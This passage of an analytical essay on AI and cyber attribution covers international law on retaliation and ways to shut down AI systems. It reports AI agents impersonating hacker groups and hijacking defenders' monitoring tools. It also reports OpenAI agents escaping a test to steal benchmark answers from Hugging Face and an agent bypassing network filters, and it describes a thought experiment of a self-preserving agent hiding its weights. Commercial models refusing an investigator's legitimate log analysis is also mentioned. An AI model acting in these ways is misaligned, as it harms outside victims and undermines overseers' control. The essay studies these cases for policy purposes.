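While these teams were publishing their findings, CERT Polska was still working on another incident from the same day. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) covers a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The plant's steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at about seven in the morning, but customers never lost heat or power. Contractors were doing maintenance, so the staff assumed one of the engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information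 only. CERT Polska knew of the other attacks and decided to investigate.

Both the attackers and the operators destroyed evidence. The attackers stopped the controllers, locked them with a password, and then wrecked the device through which they had entered. CERT Polska's laboratory recovered nothing from that device. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, which shortened the outage but permanently erased the controllers' logs.

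With so little evidence left, the investigators worked backwards from the damage and tested one explanation after another. They first suspected that the ruined device had been open to the internet, but ruled this out by checking which devices of that type had been visible at Polish addresses at the time. Then they learned that it held a SIM card for a private mobile network, which the regional grid operator used to communicate with energy sites. The mobile company's logs led them to a router at one of the wind farms. The attackers had also reset that router, but its older software happened to preserve the event log. The logs showed that the intruders had spent about a week exploring the plant, including on a Sunday and Christmas Day.

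The evidence that solved the case came from a telephone company and the memory of a router at a wind farm with a different owner. The plant's own records would probably have left the contractor under suspicion. Some devices at the plant had been attacked in the same way as those at the wind farms, which linked the two attacks. The analysis does not revisit whether the FSB or the GRU was responsible.

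### Can an AI agent pass for a known group?

The Polish attack included a small example of how AI affects attribution. The manufacturing company was hit by a different wiper, LazyWiper, and CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written most of it. One function had nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The program had no distinctive features, so CERT Polska could not use it for attribution. Evidence that a language model wrote the code may do little to identify the attacker, because many people now use language models.

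An experiment in June 2026 tested whether agents could also copy a group's habits. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had agents play five groups that security firms call advanced persistent threats, or APTs: Sandworm, two other Russian groups, a Chinese group and North Korea's Lazarus. The attacking agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.6, each with instructions drawn from its group's page in MITRE's catalogue. They attacked two practice networks, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a hospital and a government agency, with military-grade separation between its parts. One of two AI models defended the network in each run, with a 30-minute head start. There were 20 runs of about six hours, one for each combination of group, network and defending model.

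All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, compromising 2 to 12 machines, while the ten on the other network failed or ended in stalemate. The researchers then compared each agent's techniques with the catalogue entry for the real group it was playing. On the company network, 55 to 80 percent of an agent's techniques appeared in that entry. For the agents playing Sandworm, the figure was 60 percent (25 of 42).

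The agents used only 4 to 34 percent of the techniques that were in each group's catalogue entry and possible on the practice networks, so they did not necessarily resemble the groups they were imitating. Many of the matching techniques are also common to almost every intruder. Every agent began with the same scanning and password guessing, whichever group it was imitating, and differences appeared only once an agent was well inside the network. In eight of the ten company runs, the attackers took over the defenders' own monitoring tool and sent commands through it, which is not in any of the catalogue entries.

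Balassone and colleagues argue that agents could plausibly be mistaken for the real groups, but also that the agents are too generic to tell apart. The second conclusion has better support. Every agent in the experiment was assigned a group, so we don't know how many techniques an agent without one would have matched by chance. If such an agent had scored 50 percent against Sandworm's entry, assigning it Sandworm would have added very little. The experiment also compared lists of techniques, and matching a list is easier than convincing an experienced analyst.

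Even so, mediocre imitation can weaken this kind of evidence. Suppose that 80 percent of Sandworm's attacks match its known habits, and 4 percent of other attackers' attacks do too. An analyst who starts with even odds and then sees a match should be about 95 percent sure that Sandworm is responsible, because a match is 20 times as likely if it is. If agents make imitation easier, so that 40 percent of other attackers' attacks also match, a match is only twice as likely if Sandworm is responsible, and the analyst should be about 67 percent sure. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general and occurs even if Sandworm never changes its behaviour.

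The experiment barely tests the other kinds of evidence. The agents wrote no malware of their own, did not encrypt their communications and did not try to destroy traces. They worked inside a closed laboratory, so they did not need the hijacked routers and relays on which CERT Polska based its finding. Experiments of this sort also cannot test intelligence from human sources, such as an informer in Moscow. The researchers used one attacking model and their own software to run it, though a preliminary trial with different software gave similar matches for two of the groups. A newer model might do better at all of this.

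If agents built on one model keep doing the same unusual thing, such as seizing the monitoring tool, that shared behaviour may even help investigators identify the model, though it would not show who was using the model.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warns that AI might make confident attribution impossible. Attacks could become very hard to trace, and disinformation could hide the culprit. An aggressor who does not expect to get caught has little reason to hold back. The paper presents the loss of attribution as a possibility and offers no measurements. The evidence from Poland and from the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that code and habits are becoming less useful for identifying attackers, while servers and secret sources have so far remained useful.

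### When the AI company has the records

An AI company has already used records of its own model's activity to attribute one campaign. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a spying campaign in which operators used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few. The operators told the model that they worked for a security firm and were carrying out legitimate tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. The company had noticed the activity on its own systems in September, and it attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China denied involvement.

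Records like Anthropic's are about as good as evidence gets on the first of the four questions, which system acted. They also show what the operators asked for, which no victim could have known. They are weaker evidence of who the operators were, because customers can lie about their names and employers, and these customers did lie about their purpose. Linking an account to a government still requires the older kinds of evidence, and Anthropic published very little of what it had. It released no server addresses or samples that other analysts could check against their own, so readers had to trust a company with an interest in how the story was told. China's denial does not help either, since the government would have issued one whether or not it was responsible.

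### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had excellent records of an attack but did not know whose agent was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend and taken internal data and passwords. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on, but supposed that somebody had either tricked a commercial model into misbehaving or used a freely downloadable one without restrictions. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

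Both guesses about the model were reasonable but wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had reduced some of their usual refusals to test how well they could break into computer systems, and the agents had left the test environment.

OpenAI was slow to find out that its own agents were responsible. The day after the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data. (The date comes from OpenAI's technical report; Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts the contact on 16 July.) On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to odd behaviour in a test, but they did not connect it with the news. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel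 them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two because its intruder had stolen them. It added that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

OpenAI has since acknowledged that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, points out that a company that did not know for days what its agents were doing can hardly have been monitoring them well.

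Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in unusual detail. While stopping the intrusion, its staff retrieved the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and recovered about 17,600 actions from them, according to an extract in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Because no person could read that much quickly, Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze the logs and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. The commercial models it tried first, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's, refused to handle much of the material because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to use a freely downloadable Chinese model.

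The logs also contain evidence of intent. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to contain problems and answers from the test they were taking. One of the Hugging Face investigators told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a command that could destroy something in the cloud system, they used a trial mode that changes nothing. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat. In hindsight, the choice of datasets was a clue to the culprit, because someone who steals only the answers to one test is probably taking it. At the time, though, the same evidence would also have fit a careful thief with an interest in hacking tests.

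Hugging Face had complained to the police about an unknown intruder, but the intruder turned out to be OpenAI, a company whose products it knew well. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The security writer Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. He also thought that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. That is a guess about politics, but a crisis would have had time to develop in the five days between the disclosure and OpenAI's announcement.

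Neither company could have solved the case alone. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done and had even found the name of an OpenAI server, but that name could just as well have meant that the intruder had stolen from OpenAI too. OpenAI knew which agents it was running, but didn't know they had a victim until the stolen passwords matched. It told Hugging Face the same day. Another company might have kept quiet, which is one argument for a legal duty to report AI incidents. If the agents had run on a freely downloadable model on their operator's own machines, there would have been no AI company to ask, and Hugging Face would have had only its record of 17,600 actions and an open police file.

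## Retaliating against a state

A government that blames another state for an attack can respond in several ways, and the harsher responses depend on knowing more about the cause.

| Response | What it involves | What the government needs to have found |
|---|---|---|
| Public blame | Naming the state, alone or with allies | Enough to be believed; there is no legal test |
| Sanctions and similar steps | Expelling diplomats, travel bans, ending aid | No particular finding in international law, though a government's own rules usually require grounds for each name |
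| Indictments | Charging named people with crimes | Who was at the keys or gave the order, and usually what they knew or intended |
| Countermeasures | Breaking an obligation to the other state, for example by disabling servers on its soil | The act was legally the state's own and breached an obligation |
| Armed self-defence | Military force, or a cyberattack with similar effects | There was an armed attack, and who launched it |

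### Blame, sanctions and indictments

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes political from legal attribution. A prime minister who blames a neighbour based on secret intelligence is making a political attribution, which does not entitle the country to break its obligations to the neighbour. No government that has published its view of the law accepts a legal duty to disclose its evidence, though Russia has argued that states should not assign blame publicly without it. A false accusation damages the accuser's credibility, but may not break any law unless the accuser acts on it.

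Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The Plea of Necessity*, expect most responses to cyber operations to take this form. In 2016 the Obama administration expelled Russian diplomats over election interference. The European Union's first cyber sanctions, in 2020, were a travel ban and asset freeze on six people and three entities, and the joint British and EU sanctions after the Polish attacks followed the same pattern. Because retorsion is lawful whatever the cause, a state targeted by mistake has a grievance but no legal claim. But whether a sanction counts as retorsion depends on what the sanctioning state has agreed to. Freezing another government's own assets may breach several agreements, and would then have to be justified as a countermeasure.

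Prosecutors need evidence about individuals. The main hacking offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that a person intended to access a program or data and knew that the access was unauthorised. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that no court has tested how the offence applies to someone whose AI agent broke in on its own.

### When an act counts as the state's own

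The law behind the harsher responses comes largely from *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Courts and governments treat most of its articles as a statement of customary law, although the document is not a treaty. Customary law binds states because they follow it and believe they must. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

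Article 4 covers the state's organs, including its armed forces, intelligence agencies and ministries. Whatever they do in their official capacity is an act of the state, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders (Article 7). Chen and colleagues give the example of a military cyber officer who uses official computers to disable another country's power grid without permission. The state is responsible for that attack, but it would not be responsible if the same officer used his access to commit crimes purely for his own gain.

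The rules for private companies and gangs are narrower. If the law gives a company some of the government's powers, as it might for a firm hired to run national cyber defence, Article 5 treats the company much like a state organ when it uses those powers. Otherwise, a private group's conduct counts as the state's only if the group was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). If an agency tells a gang to copy a utility's files and the gang cuts off the power instead, the blackout would normally not be the state's act because it went beyond the instructions, although it would be if the agency's own staff had caused it.

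Courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. In its 1986 ruling on US support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required effective control of the particular operation, and held that financing and equipping the rebels, and even selecting their targets, was not enough. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test for organised armed groups, called overall control, which a state meets by supporting a group and helping to plan its activities in general. Chen and colleagues regard effective control as the majority view, and doubt that many hacker collectives are organised enough for the looser test to apply. Under either test, merely sheltering or tolerating hackers is not enough.

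The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies these rules to cyber operations. Nineteen experts in international law wrote it in a project led by the CCDCOE, a NATO-linked centre in Estonia, according to the centre's *Tallinn Manual* page. Lawyers use it widely, but it does not bind any government. Rule 15 covers state organs and Rule 17 covers private actors. Malik and colleagues note the experts' warning that tracing an operation to government computers is usually not enough to show that the government was behind it. Attackers can work through machines they have hijacked, as they did with the routers in the Polish case.

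### Countermeasures

Breaking into servers in another country is ordinarily unlawful. A victim state may be allowed to do it as a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, against a state that has wronged it. Rule 20 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 confirms that a countermeasure may be a cyber operation. The detailed limits are in Articles 49 to 53 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility.

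A state may take countermeasures only to get the responsible state to stop and to make good the damage. Punishment is not a lawful purpose, so if the responsible state has already done both, the victim may not take countermeasures. Their effects should be reversible as far as possible. They must also be proportionate to the injury, even if ending the attack would take more. Arimatsu and Schmitt point out that a state may therefore have the means to stop a hostile operation but be barred from using them because they would do much more harm than the operation itself. A state also cannot take countermeasures against an attack that it only expects.

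Before retaliating, the victim must call on the other state to meet its obligations, give it notice of the planned retaliation and offer to negotiate. Costa Rica's official statement on the subject describes these steps as a way to avoid escalation into conflict. In an emergency the victim may skip the notice and the offer. I think it should be reluctant to skip them when an AI agent may be involved, because asking the other government to stop the attack also gives that government a chance to discover that one of its companies has lost control of an agent. OpenAI and Hugging Face had to be in contact to establish whose agents had broken in.

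Small countries may be unable to carry out a cyber countermeasure. Estonia holds that other states may help them, but France disagrees, and the law is unsettled.

### Who pays when the wrong state is hit

The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 21* describes a false flag operation in which State A attacks State B's power grid and plants evidence that points to State C. B's intelligence services believe the evidence, and B retaliates with a cyberattack that causes blackouts across C.

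B is responsible for the blackouts in C. A countermeasure requires a wrongful act by the state it is aimed at, and C had done nothing. B's honest belief does not excuse it, because the rules on countermeasures are objective and the Articles do not list mistake as an excuse. The International Law Commission (2001) warned in its draft commentary that a state which takes countermeasures on its own assessment of the facts does so "at its own risk". B therefore owes C full reparation.

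A is responsible for the original attack on B, but not for what B did to C, because A did not assist, direct or coerce B in the retaliation. Deceiving another state into attacking a third does not in itself breach international law. C can therefore claim only against B, which was itself a victim, and may take its own countermeasures if B refuses to stop or pay.

This allocation gives a government a good reason to check its evidence before it acts. It gives a forger no reason to hold back.

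### How much proof?

International courts use several standards of proof. The lowest is prima facie evidence, which is enough unless someone rebuts it. The next is the preponderance of evidence, which means that the evidence for a claim outweighs the evidence against it. Clear and convincing evidence makes the claim substantially more likely to be true than not. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is used mainly in criminal trials, though the International Court of Justice has asked for "fully conclusive" evidence of exceptionally grave charges such as genocide. The Cyber Law Toolkit finds that international courts tend to use the clear and convincing standard when they judge countermeasures.

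It is unclear whether any of these standards applies outside court, when a government is deciding how to respond to a blackout. The European lawyers in Chen's group think that international law sets no standard there, so a state acts on the evidence it has and bears the legal consequences if it is wrong. Their Chinese colleagues think that the evidence must meet some threshold before a state acts, although they concede that nobody has defined it. Governments have been vague too. Germany asks for "a sufficient level of confidence" and Estonia for reasonable certainty, while Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify lowering the standard.

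According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view is that a more severe response requires more proof. The Tallinn experts instead tied the amount of proof to the severity of the original breach. A more severe breach usually leads to a more severe response, but not always. A government that has suffered a terrible attack and is considering only an expulsion of diplomats would need strong evidence under the Tallinn standard but much less under the prevailing one. Tying proof to the response seems better to me, because the response harms an innocent state if the attribution is wrong.

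The experts also advised states to act as reasonable states would in similar circumstances. The Cyber Law Toolkit lists relevant factors, including how reliable, direct and specific the information is. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country still commits a wrongful act, even if its attribution was reasonable.

Chen's group also disagreed about whether a state may base public attribution on evidence it gathered illegally, for instance by breaking into foreign networks. The Chinese lawyers would not allow it. The Europeans would if the attribution is correct, though they would hold the state separately responsible for the break-in.

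### Necessity, which needs no culprit

Article 25 allows a state to break an obligation out of necessity, without showing that anyone has wronged it. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation or of the international community. A state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the emergency. Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual applies the same rule to cyber operations.

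Arimatsu and Schmitt describe necessity as "agnostic as to the source of the harm" and consider it an overlooked option for cyberattacks of unknown origin. Electricity and clean water would almost certainly qualify as essential interests. The harm need not be physical, and the Netherlands has given the loss of nearly the whole internet as an example. The peril must be real or objectively likely, not merely possible. However, most of the Tallinn experts would let a state act well before the harm occurred if it had reliable intelligence and was about to lose its last chance to prevent the harm.

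Suppose an AI agent is opening breakers across a country's grid, and engineers trace its commands to a data centre abroad. Nobody knows who runs the agent. If the host government is able and willing to switch the machines off, the victim must let it do so, because breaking in is not the only way to stop the attack. If the host cannot be reached or cannot act, the victim may be justified in disabling the machines remotely, provided no less harmful method would work. If the same data centre also runs the host country's hospitals, shutting it down may be unlawful however severe the harm to the victim. If the agent came from one of the victim's own companies, the host could argue that the victim had contributed to the emergency. Even if disabling the machines is justified, the victim may have to compensate the data centre's owner, because Article 27 leaves that question open.

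Necessity therefore depends on the first of the four attribution questions, which system acted. The victim can act without knowing who operated the agent or whether anyone meant harm, but it needs good evidence that these machines are causing the blackout and that disabling them will probably end it. If the machines are only relaying commands from somewhere else, the victim will have broken into a foreign data centre without stopping the attack.

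The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether necessity ever permits force. Some thought that only self-defence or the UN Security Council could justify it, while others did not want to leave a state helpless against an attack it could not attribute. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an essay on Rule 26, argues that the rule is less settled than the manual suggests, that it is easy to abuse, and that frequent use could increase the risk of misperception and conflict. The target country sees an intrusion into its computers and may not believe the explanation.

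### Self-defence and honest mistakes

Article 51 of the UN Charter permits force in response to an armed attack, and Rule 71 of the manual extends this to cyber operations. The International Court of Justice counts only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, whereas the United States says that any illegal use of force qualifies. An operation that kills people or destroys equipment on a large scale would probably meet either test. An operation that only stops systems from working is a much less clear case. When Arimatsu and Schmitt wrote in 2021, only France had openly said that such an operation could be an armed attack, and no state had invoked self-defence against a cyber operation.

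States and courts also disagree about whether self-defence is allowed against attackers who have no state behind them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council and NATO treated it as available against al-Qaeda, but the International Court of Justice has since seemed reluctant to accept this. The United States and some others also claim a right to strike such attackers inside a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them. Many governments regard this as a breach of that country's sovereignty.

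Lawyers disagree about whether a good-faith mistake should count in a government's favour when it uses force against a state that did not attack it. Much of the recent argument concerns Flight PS752, a Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in January 2020, hours after firing missiles at US forces in Iraq. The plane had just left Tehran, and all 176 people on board were killed. Iran said an air defence crew had mistaken it for a hostile missile.

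On the strict view, a state either faced an armed attack or did not, and its beliefs are irrelevant. The International Court took a similar view in 2003, in a case about US strikes on Iranian oil platforms, holding that the necessity requirement in self-defence is strict and objective. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* proposes strict liability for mistakes about whether an attack occurred. The opposing argument is that a government under attack has to decide on what it knows at the time, and that no government could comply with a rule that ignores this. Regojo Montero, in a student thesis, takes the middle position that a reasonable mistake should reduce what the state has to pay. He does not think Iran would benefit, because he considers its mistake in downing the flight negligent.

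The middle position has some appeal for compensation after a single missile strike, but less for a war begun on false evidence, partly because a skilled forger can make a mistake look reasonable. *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* (2019) warns that the technical difficulty of tracing cyberattacks makes such mistakes more likely.

### The same blackout with three causes

Suppose an AI agent running in one country opens breakers across a neighbouring country's grid. The power is out for two days, several large transformers burn out and eleven people die.

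In the first version, the country's military cyber agency sent the agent to carry out the attack. The attack is therefore attributable to the state under Article 4, and the neighbour may take countermeasures once it has made its demands. It could arguably also use force in self-defence, but only if force were necessary to stop the attack or prevent another, not as revenge for an attack that is over.

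The state is still responsible if the agency told the agent only to map the grid and the software exceeded its orders. Malik and colleagues explain that Article 4 applies when a military command deploys an autonomous system, no matter who or what carried out the act. The case for self-defence is weaker, because force is hard to call necessary against a state that is trying to recall its own agent, even though most of the Tallinn experts thought that scale and effects decide whether an act is an armed attack, whatever its author intended. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* finds that autonomy raises few wholly new legal questions here but makes unintended effects, and so breaches of the law, more likely.

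In the second version, the agent belongs to a private laboratory and has escaped from a test. The laboratory is not an organ of the state, and nobody in government instructed or controlled it. Unless the government failed in some duty of its own, the neighbour has no right to take countermeasures against the country, even though the damage is the same. It can ask the government for help, sue the laboratory, and act against the agent if the legal conditions for necessity are met. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, HSF Kramer thought that claims for damages would fit existing law more easily than criminal charges.

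This result could change if the laboratory had legal authority to carry out cyber defence for the government and the agent was doing that work. Article 5 might then make the state responsible even for acts beyond its instructions. An ordinary research contract would not have this effect. The state could also become responsible after the event under Article 11 if it acknowledged the conduct and adopted it as its own, though merely approving of the blackout would not be enough. Some lawyers think that a state adopts an operation if it uses its own cyber forces to protect it from being stopped, so a government that defended a valuable agent against the neighbour's attempts to disable it would be taking a serious legal risk.

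In the third version, the government knew about the agent and did nothing. The outcome then depends on due diligence, a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. The leading case concerns two British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in 1946, killing 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

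Rules 6 and 7 of the Tallinn Manual apply this duty to cyber operations. A state must take all feasible measures to end an operation from its territory that affects other states' rights and has serious adverse consequences for them. A state that has no means of stopping the agent has not breached the duty. Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, consider attribution straightforward when officials could have acted and did not, because the failure is the state's own. The neighbour has to prove what officials knew, not that the government controlled the laboratory, and it can help to create that proof by sending them a formal warning while the agent is still active.

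Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. Israel says it does not, because states have cooperated voluntarily and their practice is too limited to create a customary rule. Germany, relying on the Corfu Channel case, says it does, for operations by private groups as well as by states. Arimatsu and Schmitt found that most states with a firm position shared Germany's view, but they still call the rule's existence controversial. Israel's argument is strongest if the duty depends on a record of states treating it as law in cyber cases, which Germany considers unnecessary because a general rule about territory already covers the computers there. If the duty applies, a country that hosts many of the world's servers could face countermeasures over attacks it had no part in planning.

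The neighbour's options in the third version are the same as in the second if Israel is right, but if Germany is right, countermeasures become available. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 06* gives a similar example, in which a country repeatedly fails to help others stop attacks from its territory and then suffers a cyberattack itself. Countermeasures would still have to be proportionate. The government could argue that it should answer only for the harm it failed to prevent, which may be very little if it learned about the agent an hour before the power came back. Inaction by itself is not an armed attack, so anyone who wanted to bomb the laboratory would have to rely on the disputed doctrine of the unwilling or unable state.

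### What retaliation can deter

A government that does not respond to a deliberate blackout may invite another, from the same attacker or from others watching. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, argues for firm responses to operations that cause physical disruption. Leaders can play down a stolen file, but they can hardly deny a blackout or an exploding substation, and the public will expect them to act quickly. The paper also treats loss of control over an operation as a sign of irresponsibility, and it judges operations that injure or kill people by their effects, whatever the operators intended. It cites evidence that states use cyber operations more to relieve pressure than to escalate, which would make a limited response less dangerous than it sounds.

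This is a good argument about the agency in the first version. A threat deters people who are considering an act if they expect to be worse off for doing it. A commander who expects sanctions may leave the grid alone, or at least test a mapping agent properly before releasing it. At the laboratory, nobody was considering an attack, so the threat had no decision to change.

A duty to pay compensation for companies' accidents would give governments the same incentive to regulate those companies better as punishing the country would, with less danger. A due diligence obligation, where it applies, already covers governments that could have stopped the harm and chose not to. Retaliation for accidents would also discourage honesty, because a government that expected to lose its own power grid after a confession like OpenAI's might order its companies to stay silent.

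The threat of retaliation against a country will not deter an AI agent that came from it unless the agent's instructions or training give it a reason to care about that country. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, and a threat to American exports would have been irrelevant to that goal. Retaliation could also prolong the attack. If the victim bombs the laboratory or cuts the country's data links, the engineers who know how to stop the agent may lose contact with it while copies on machines elsewhere keep running.

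## Shutting down an AI system

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which specialised chips use to compute output. An agent combines a model with ordinary software that turns the output into actions, such as logging in to a server, and feeds the results back to the model. If the model stops producing output, the agent makes no new decisions. But a program it has already left on somebody else's computer will keep running, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can start the same model again. Shutting down an AI system therefore involves several jobs, for which different people are responsible.

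| Step | Who must act | What they need to know first | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a run in a laboratory | The developer | Which job is misbehaving | Programs and copies outside the laboratory |
| Revoking accounts and passwords | The AI company for its accounts; each online service for its own passwords | Which account the attacker uses, and which passwords the agent holds | A model on the attacker's own machines |
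| Isolating a data centre | The operator, or a government with the power to order it | Whether the model runs there, and who else depends on the building | Copies in other buildings |
| Removing copies elsewhere | The owner of each machine, or police with a court's permission | Where every copy is | Any copy they miss |

### Ending a run inside a laboratory

Developers can shut down an AI system most easily because they own the machines. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central switch, also called Control Room, for every research job that uses one of the company's models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps. A job first registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough to run) and gives it an identifier. The job includes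 this identifier in every request to an inference engine, the system that runs the model. Before answering, the engine checks whether Control Room still authorises the job. Once a person or a monitoring program orders a stop, the job is no longer authorised and the model produces nothing more for it.

The job's own code can keep running, but without access to a model. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI put the switch in the engines because researchers write and often change the code for individual jobs, which makes that code a poor place for a critical safeguard. A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engines reuse recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests.

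Those 35 seconds start only when somebody has decided to stop the job, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. An incident in September 2026 shows how long that decision can take. An agent in training, trying to identify the author of a blog post, reached an outside chatbot through the domain name system, the internet's address book, which OpenAI had not filtered tightly enough. A monitor raised the alarm after about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether they were supposed to end it before somebody eventually did so by hand. Control Room may prevent the failure to stop automatically, but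 it can't settle whether a reviewer should end a run.

OpenAI had already said in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the September alert counted as serious, the training run continued for about five times as long as the rule allowed. Stopping by default suits a laboratory, where a mistaken stop wastes some computing time and delays an experiment.

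Detection can take weeks. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian government health portal without permission. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September. A faster shutdown switch would have made no difference during those 54 days, because nobody knew there was anything to stop.

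Control Room also works only on OpenAI's research machines. The company's public services run separately and have their own means of taking a model down. If a thief or an agent copied the weights to a computer elsewhere, that computer would run the model without checking with Control Room. Anyone can run a freely downloadable model outside its developer's control from the day of release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) puts more weight on keeping models contained. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

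### Accounts, passwords and data centres

A company that sells access to a model can close a customer's account within minutes once it knows which account to close. The victim of an attack usually can't identify the account, because the commands it sees come from a hijacked router. It has to ask each AI company to search its records for matching activity.

Passwords stolen by an AI agent still work after the agent's account is shut down, because only the service that accepts a password can cancel it. Until the service does so, anyone who finds the agent's files can use the passwords in them. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face's passwords in such files, in another company's storage. OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that got past security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and some of those agents had used exposed passwords to enter online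 services.

A data centre's operator can cut the building's outside connections or its power. Cutting the connections leaves the model running but unable to reach anything outside. Cutting the power is more certain, but it destroys the evidence in the machines' memory and stops every other customer's work. Large commercial models run in several data centres at once, so isolating one may only shift the load to the others. In September 2025, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said the industry should build kill switches into chips and clusters. Safety software depends on the hardware carrying out its commands, and Ho did not want to rely on that with models he called "really devious", according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*.

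### Copies on other people's machines

Police have some experience removing unwanted software from computers they do not own. In January 2024, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had deleted malware from hundreds of American home and office routers that the Volt Typhoon intruders were using. The owners had not noticed the malware. The warrant covered only routers in the United States, and a router could be infected again after its owner restarted it.

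An AI agent that tried to preserve itself would be harder to remove. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights among thousands of home devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing their emergency measures, the program reassembles the model and restarts it. The scenario is a thought experiment, and the agent would need to have planned far ahead and stolen passwords in bulk. It explains why Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the system from acting, from threat neutralisation, which ensures it can't return. If officials lift containment too soon, they will have to contain the system again. The surest remedy is to leave the networks off or replace the equipment, but he doubts that anyone would accept that unless the damage had already been enormous.

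The best time to shut down an escaped AI system is early. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable system has escaped its developer but still depends on a few machines that investigators can identify. Switching off those machines may end the incident, but it may also destroy evidence of who, if anyone, sent the agent. During that window, stopping the system is probably worth losing the evidence.

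### Last-resort options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options the United States might use alone and at short notice if an uncontrolled AI system had spread around the world and was threatening the government's survival and human welfare on a large scale. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, though Vermeer expects those to be better whenever the target is known.

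One option is to use AI against the rogue AI. Vermeer considers two designs, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing time, leaving less for the rogue system. A "hunter/killer" would find the rogue system and delete it. To win, the hunter/killer might need as much independence as the rogue system, and its makers could then lose control of it too. An off switch in either program would help afterwards, but the rogue system might find the switch and use it first. Defenders would have one advantage, because they could run their program on whole data centres while the rogue system had to steal computing time. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the others.

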